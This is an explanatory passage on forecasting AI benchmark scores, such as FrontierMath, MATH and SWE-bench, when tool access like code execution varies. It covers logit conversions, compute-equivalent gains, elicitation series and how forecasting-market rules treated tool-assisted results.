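OpenAI's two FrontierMath scores for o3-mini, about 9% and 32%, are 1.56 logits apart, though longer reasoning probably explains part of the jump. Epoch AI illustrates slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, the coding test WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and the puzzle test ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. Rising from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. A jump of 1.56 logits would equal 1.56 / 0.21 ≈ 7 points with the steeper slope and 1.56 / 0.08 ≈ 20 points with the shallower one. At 14 points a year, that is about six months of progress with the steeper slope and 17 with the shallower one.

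Epoch AI's pages on the index don't give a slope for FrontierMath, but the earlier data table allows an estimate. It lists 41 FrontierMath scores above zero, each with the ECI of the model and setting that produced it. A straight line fitted to the logits of these scores against ECI has a slope of about 0.19, which makes the jump equivalent to about 8 points. This estimate is rough because many of the scores are rounded to 1% or 2%, where half a percentage point changes the logit a great deal.

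The slope and the jump also have to be measured on the same score scale. Epoch AI found errors in 43% of the old FrontierMath problems in Tiers 1–3, and the index now rescales those scores so that 57% counts as full marks. This correction would raise o3-mini's scores from 9% and 32% to 16% and 56%, and the jump between them from 1.56 to 1.92 logits. Dividing 1.92 by a slope estimated from uncorrected scores would overstate the number of points.

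These conversions give the capability gain that the jump would imply if FrontierMath were the only evidence. The index itself would rise much less. If a model has eight equally informative benchmarks and tools inflate one of them by the equivalent of 8 ECI points, its ECI rises by about 1 point. With the minimum of four benchmarks, it rises by about 2. Epoch AI also calculates an index for mathematics alone, which requires only two mathematics benchmarks, so the same jump could add about 4 points to it.

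### Compute-equivalent gain

Another way to express a tool gain is in training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define the compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement in four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute *C*, without the enhancement.
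2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute *C*, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute *C*′ that a model would need to reach that higher performance without the enhancement.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

A gain of 5 means that the enhancement improves performance on that test as much as increasing training compute fivefold would. The measure is meant to allow comparisons between techniques tested on different benchmarks.

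Davidson and colleagues use Toolformer as their example for tools. It is a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translation system and a calendar. Toolformer beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so Davidson and colleagues estimate that tools improved scores on those tests by more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. Teaching Toolformer to use its tools took about 0.1% as much compute as its original training.

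The estimate is rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and say they don't have high confidence in any single figure. Toolformer and GPT-3 also come from different model families, so some of the difference may come from their data and training methods. The gain also depended heavily on the task. On other question-answering tests, Toolformer beat a model with about seven times its compute, but it showed no significant improvement in translation, even though it could call a translation system.

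A figure like this enters a trend as a level shift. If text-only logits rise by *κ* for every tenfold increase in training compute, and tools add *γ* logits, then

compute-equivalent gain = 10<sup>*γ*/*κ*</sup>.

With *γ* = 1.5 and *κ* = 1, the gain is about 32. With *κ* = 0.5, it is 1,000, although the tool adds the same amount to the score. The gain is largest where extra compute helps least, so it is a poor guide to how useful a tool is overall.

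Arithmetic is the extreme case. A calculator multiplies two ten-digit numbers correctly every time. A text-only model might need vastly more compute to match it, or might never match it at any size, in which case *C*′ doesn't exist. But the calculator doesn't help the model read a contract or plan a proof, whereas more training compute usually improves many abilities at once. Davidson and colleagues make the same point, and their example of an enhancement that helps in one domain is learning to use a calculator. The largest figure in their survey, above 3,900, comes from training GPT-3 to follow instructions. It applies to following instructions, and the same training didn't improve results on many other language tests.

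Adding the logarithm of such a figure to a forecast of general ability would therefore be a mistake. Adding it to a forecast of one benchmark can be reasonable if the figure comes from that benchmark and from models of a similar size. Davidson and colleagues calculated each gain at the scale of the original experiment, and they note that some enhancements help larger models more.

### Separate series for low and high elicitation

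In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) fitted two series to account for changing scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two scores on SWE-bench Verified were almost 30 points apart, which convinced them that one curve could not describe both simple and elaborate scaffolds. They use "elicitation" to mean the effort testers put into scaffolds, tools and prompts.

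Their forecast works in two steps. They first fit a straight line to the ratings of the best models over time, using Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. Then they fit an S-shaped curve that turns a rating into a benchmark score:

rating = *c* × date + *d*

score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*e* × rating + *f*)</sup>).

In this method, the rate of progress comes from the Arena ratings, and the scaffold affects only the curve that converts a rating into a score, so a better scaffold for SWE-bench can't make the underlying models seem to improve faster. When the researchers tested the method on past results for 38 models, its typical error for the best models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates.

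For the low series, they ran 17 models on one scaffold with a Bash shell, a Python shell and a file editor, and a limit of 50 messages per run. For the high series, they combined those scores with results from public leaderboards. The forecasts for January 2026 were as follows:

| Benchmark | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |

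The gap between the high and low series is 1.74 logits on SWE-bench Verified but only 0.46 on Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues think this is because testers had put much less work into scaffolds for Cybench. The gap therefore partly reflects past effort, and more work on scaffolds could widen it without any new model. Pimpale and colleagues expected the high series to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026 and the low series almost two years later, in January 2028.

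The low series better measures how the models themselves improve on these tasks because its conditions stay fixed. By design, it underestimates what a determined user could achieve. The high series comes closer, but the researchers acknowledge that its scaffolds differ from one score to the next.

The combined series also includes all the results from the simple scaffold, so it isn't purely a series of high-elicitation scores. If the leaderboard results come mostly from newer models, the combined curve will be too steep, just as the pooled line was in the invented series. If they are spread evenly across older and newer models, the curve will run between the two levels of elicitation and underestimate the scores from the best scaffolds. An analyst who uses this design to compare text-only scores with code-execution scores should keep the text-only scores out of the upper series.

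## Forecasting scores when tool access may change

A fitted trend predicts a score under one tool condition, but a forecasting question may resolve on a score obtained under another. When OpenAI announced o3-mini in January 2025, the model had solved about 9% of FrontierMath in a single text-only attempt. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that it solved 20% with eight attempts and 32% with Python. A question about o3-mini's best score could have resolved on any of these numbers, depending on its rules.

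A forecaster has to find out which tools the question allows, whether the tools or the test could change before the closing date, and who decides doubtful cases. The written rules often don't cover some of this.

### A restriction in a comment

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group, which had helped create MATH, started a contest to forecast the best scores on MATH and three other benchmarks as of each June from 2022 to 2025. Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, expected 12.7% on MATH for June 2022, but the result was 50.3% (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). Google's Minerva achieved that score using text alone, so tools did not cause the forecasting error.

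The companion question covers MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exams. Under Hypermind's rule, quoted on the public forecasting site Metaculus in *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, eligible models "must not have been specifically trained on data from the MMLU dataset", and the score had to appear in a paper or an official announcement. The rule doesn't mention tools. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, describes the target for both tests as the "highest credibly claimed benchmark accuracy by any ML system", subject to rules such as no training on the test set.

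Then Zhou and colleagues reported 84.3% on MATH with GPT-4 Code Interpreter, and readers of Steinhardt's post asked whether such a score would count. One saw nothing in the Metaculus question that ruled it out. Another, who had helped collect the human scores on MATH, replied that a comment under an earlier Metaculus question had excluded calculators at the beginning of 2022. They argued that a script can try 1,000 options on many AIME problems, so the test "loses nearly all the signal". They thought a calculator seemed fine on MMLU, because many of the exams behind it allow one.

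The official MATH result for June 2023 was 69.6%. Steinhardt's median forecast for 2024 was 80.7%, and AI experts in a separate tournament had a median of 80%. If results obtained by running code counted, models had passed both medians by August 2023; otherwise, they were still more than ten points short.

Barnett (2021) posed the earlier question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, which resolved at 94.8% at the start of 2025. By then, OpenAI's o1 had reached about 95% using text alone, so the dispute no longer mattered.

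### The rules for FrontierMath

Some later questions deal with tools directly. On the prediction market Manifold, *What will be o3's score on FrontierMath?* includes the rule "Tool usage, including running Python and accessing the web, is allowed." In Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >30% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, the creator counts "any fully-automated computer method", which seems to include a model with Python, but keeps some discretion over which results are valid.

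The most detailed rule comes from the yearly survey by AI Digest, a publisher of AI explainers, and is reproduced in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* It permits "Tool assistance, scaffolding, and any other inference-time elicitation techniques" if the system has no systematic unfair advantage over human solvers, such as internet access that they lacked. The computing also can't cost more than paying people to do the same work, and nobody may grade several answers and keep the best. That last restriction probably mattered a lot. One trader pointed out in late 2025 that all of Epoch AI's runs combined had solved 57% of the problems, while the survey question resolved at 40.7%.

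Traders still disagreed about whether OpenAI's 32% for o3-mini should count. One thought a score was meaningless unless every model took the test the same way. Another replied that the whole system matters, including its scaffold, because that is what people will use. The decision wasn't up to the traders, but the rule fits the second view better.

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) shows how the survey's organisers handled doubtful scores. They marked o3's 24% on FrontierMath as unconfirmed because they weren't sure what it had cost. They rejected o3's 71.7% on the software test SWE-bench Verified because it was the best of five attempts.

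Some forecasters started from that rejected score. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* lists 71.7% as the baseline after o3's announcement, and reports that some respondents cited it to argue that the benchmark would soon saturate. The median forecast was 88% and the result was 80.9%. Forecasts may have been too high partly because this baseline didn't meet the question's rules. On FrontierMath, o3's 24% was also a poor baseline, since Epoch AI later measured about 10% for the released model. The median forecast there was still almost exactly right, at 40%.

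For 2026, Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* repeats the survey's rule on tools. It adds that an updated edition of the test will count if it has "comparable difficulty", and gives the final decision to Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Lifland also had the final decision in 2025, so he kept his own forecasts anonymous.

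After GPT-5.4 came out, traders in this market put the chance of a score of 90% or more at 4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected edition in September. The rules had allowed tools from the start, so a change in tool access can't explain why traders had thought such a score so unlikely. Whether the 97.6% counts depends on how Lifland judges the corrected edition and the cost of the run.

Other question writers treated new editions differently. Another Manifold market counts only the original FrontierMath, even if Epoch AI adds problems later. That rule doesn't cover corrected problems. Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks* asked for the best scores on four tests before September 2026. Metaculus resolved three parts and annulled the one about FrontierMath Tier 4, possibly because Epoch AI had revised the problem set in June.

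A forecaster can also misread whether a question allows tools. The page for Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* lists "tool use is not allowed" among the factors against a "yes". Those factors don't set the resolution rules, and Epoch AI's standard scaffold gives every model Python. If the question had excluded tools, Epoch AI's ordinary results could not have settled it.

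When a question resolves on a leaderboard, the forecaster has to check how the leaderboard's models are tested. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's model will be ranked first as of 18 December 2026* (2026) will resolve on the ranks for Humanity's Last Exam that the Center for AI Safety reports that day, with whatever tools the center allows then. For a question that relied on Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025*, a set of 45 practice problems in the style of AIME, the best evidence of how models are tested would be the published prompt, which contains an instruction to solve the problem step by step and no mention of tools.

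### Weighting the conditions

If the rules are silent, the forecaster can make a separate forecast for each condition and weight it by the probability that this condition will count. With *w* as the probability that a score with code execution settles the question, the chance of passing a threshold *x* is

P(score > *x*) = *w* P<sub>code</sub>(score > *x*) + (1 − *w*) P<sub>text</sub>(score > *x*).

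The weight given to scores with code execution depends on whether the question's resolver will accept them and whether someone will publish one before the closing date.

The numbers in this example are invented. Forecasters must predict whether the best published score on a test will pass 70% within a year, and the rules don't specify whether tools are allowed. The best text-only score is now 50%, a logit of 0. Extending the text-only trend gives a logit of 0.5 in a year, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Paired comparisons on similar models suggest that tools add 1.0 logits, with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, the forecast with code is a logit of 1.5 with a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.

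The forecaster estimates a 70% chance that the question's author would accept a score obtained by running code, and an 80% chance that, if so, someone would publish one in time. The forecast with code therefore gets a weight of *w* = 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the text-only forecast gets the remaining 0.44.

| Best score | If text-only counts | If code counts | Weighted forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 38% | 1% | 17% |
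| 60–70% | 50% | 8% | 27% |
| 70–80% | 12% | 31% | 23% |
| 80–90% | 0% | 51% | 29% |
| Above 90% | 0% | 8% | 5% |

The columns may not add up to 100% because of rounding. The chance of passing 70% is 56%, compared with 12% for text-only scores and 90% for scores with code.

Averaging the two predicted scores instead of the probabilities would be a mistake. The medians are 62% and 82%, and their weighted average, 73%, falls in the 70–80% band, which is less likely than the band on either side. A forecaster who gave 73% with a narrow margin would probably be wrong whichever condition counted.

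Asking the question's author whether tools are allowed could improve the forecast more than refining the trend. If the author accepts code, *w* rises to 0.8 and the forecast rises to 75%. If the author rules it out, the forecast drops to 12%.

Other conditions, such as web search or a new edition of the problems, can have their own forecasts and weights, as long as all the weights add up to 1. Any of the trend models that separate the tool conditions can produce the forecasts. If results obtained by running code already count and the baseline includes them, adding the tool gain would count it twice.

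### How quickly text-only models caught up

Code execution reached published scores in stages. In 2022 researchers prompted models to write programs and ran them. In 2023 ChatGPT's Code Interpreter made the interpreter part of a product. In 2025 developers began to report results for reasoning models that they had trained to use Python, including o3 and o4-mini in April. On three of the older tests, a text-only model later matched or passed a leading early score with code:

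| Test | Score with code | Later text-only score | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.4%, Codex with 40 votes, November 2022 | 92.0%, GPT-4, March 2023 | 4 months |
| MATH | 84.3%, GPT-4 Code Interpreter with 16 votes, August 2023 | About 95%, o1, September 2024 | 13 months |
| AIME 2025 | 99.5%, o4-mini, April 2025 | 100%, GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025 | 8 months |

OpenAI reported the last of these scores itself, and the AIME problems had been public since February 2025. Some of them may have been in GPT-5.2's training data, so the 100% is weaker evidence of progress than it looks.

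A result from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad avoids that problem because the questions were new. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems and earned 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. According to OpenAI, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former medallists recruited by OpenAI graded the proofs. There is no matching score with code, so the result doesn't measure how much tools would raise the score, but it does show that a text-only model could do far more than make up for not having a calculator.

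Text-only models can catch up with an older model's score with tools even if the gain from tools stays the same. In the table, a newer text-only model overtakes an older model with code, but the newer model might also improve with code. GPT-4 did on GSM8K, where Chen and colleagues reported 97.2% with programs. If text-only scores rise by *β* logits a year and tools always add *γ* logits, text-only models reach today's score with tools after *γ*/*β* years. With *γ* = 1.0 and *β* = 1.5, that takes eight months.

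For a question that allows only text, today's score with code is therefore a rough guide to what text-only models might reach in about a year. But this estimate is based on three tests that models later nearly saturated. On tests where progress is slower, text-only scores may take much longer to catch up.

Near a test's ceiling, even a paired comparison gives little information about how much the tool helps elsewhere. If code always adds 1.5 logits, a model that scores 50% with text alone gains 32 points, while one that scores 99% gains only 0.8.

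AIME also favours text-only models because every problem has a short solution that a strong enough model can find by hand. Some FrontierMath problems may be impractical to solve without a long calculation, however well the model reasons. A forecaster who has seen the gap between models with and without code close on AIME should still expect code to matter on FrontierMath. How much it matters is very uncertain, since Epoch AI's ordinary results have no text-only baseline.
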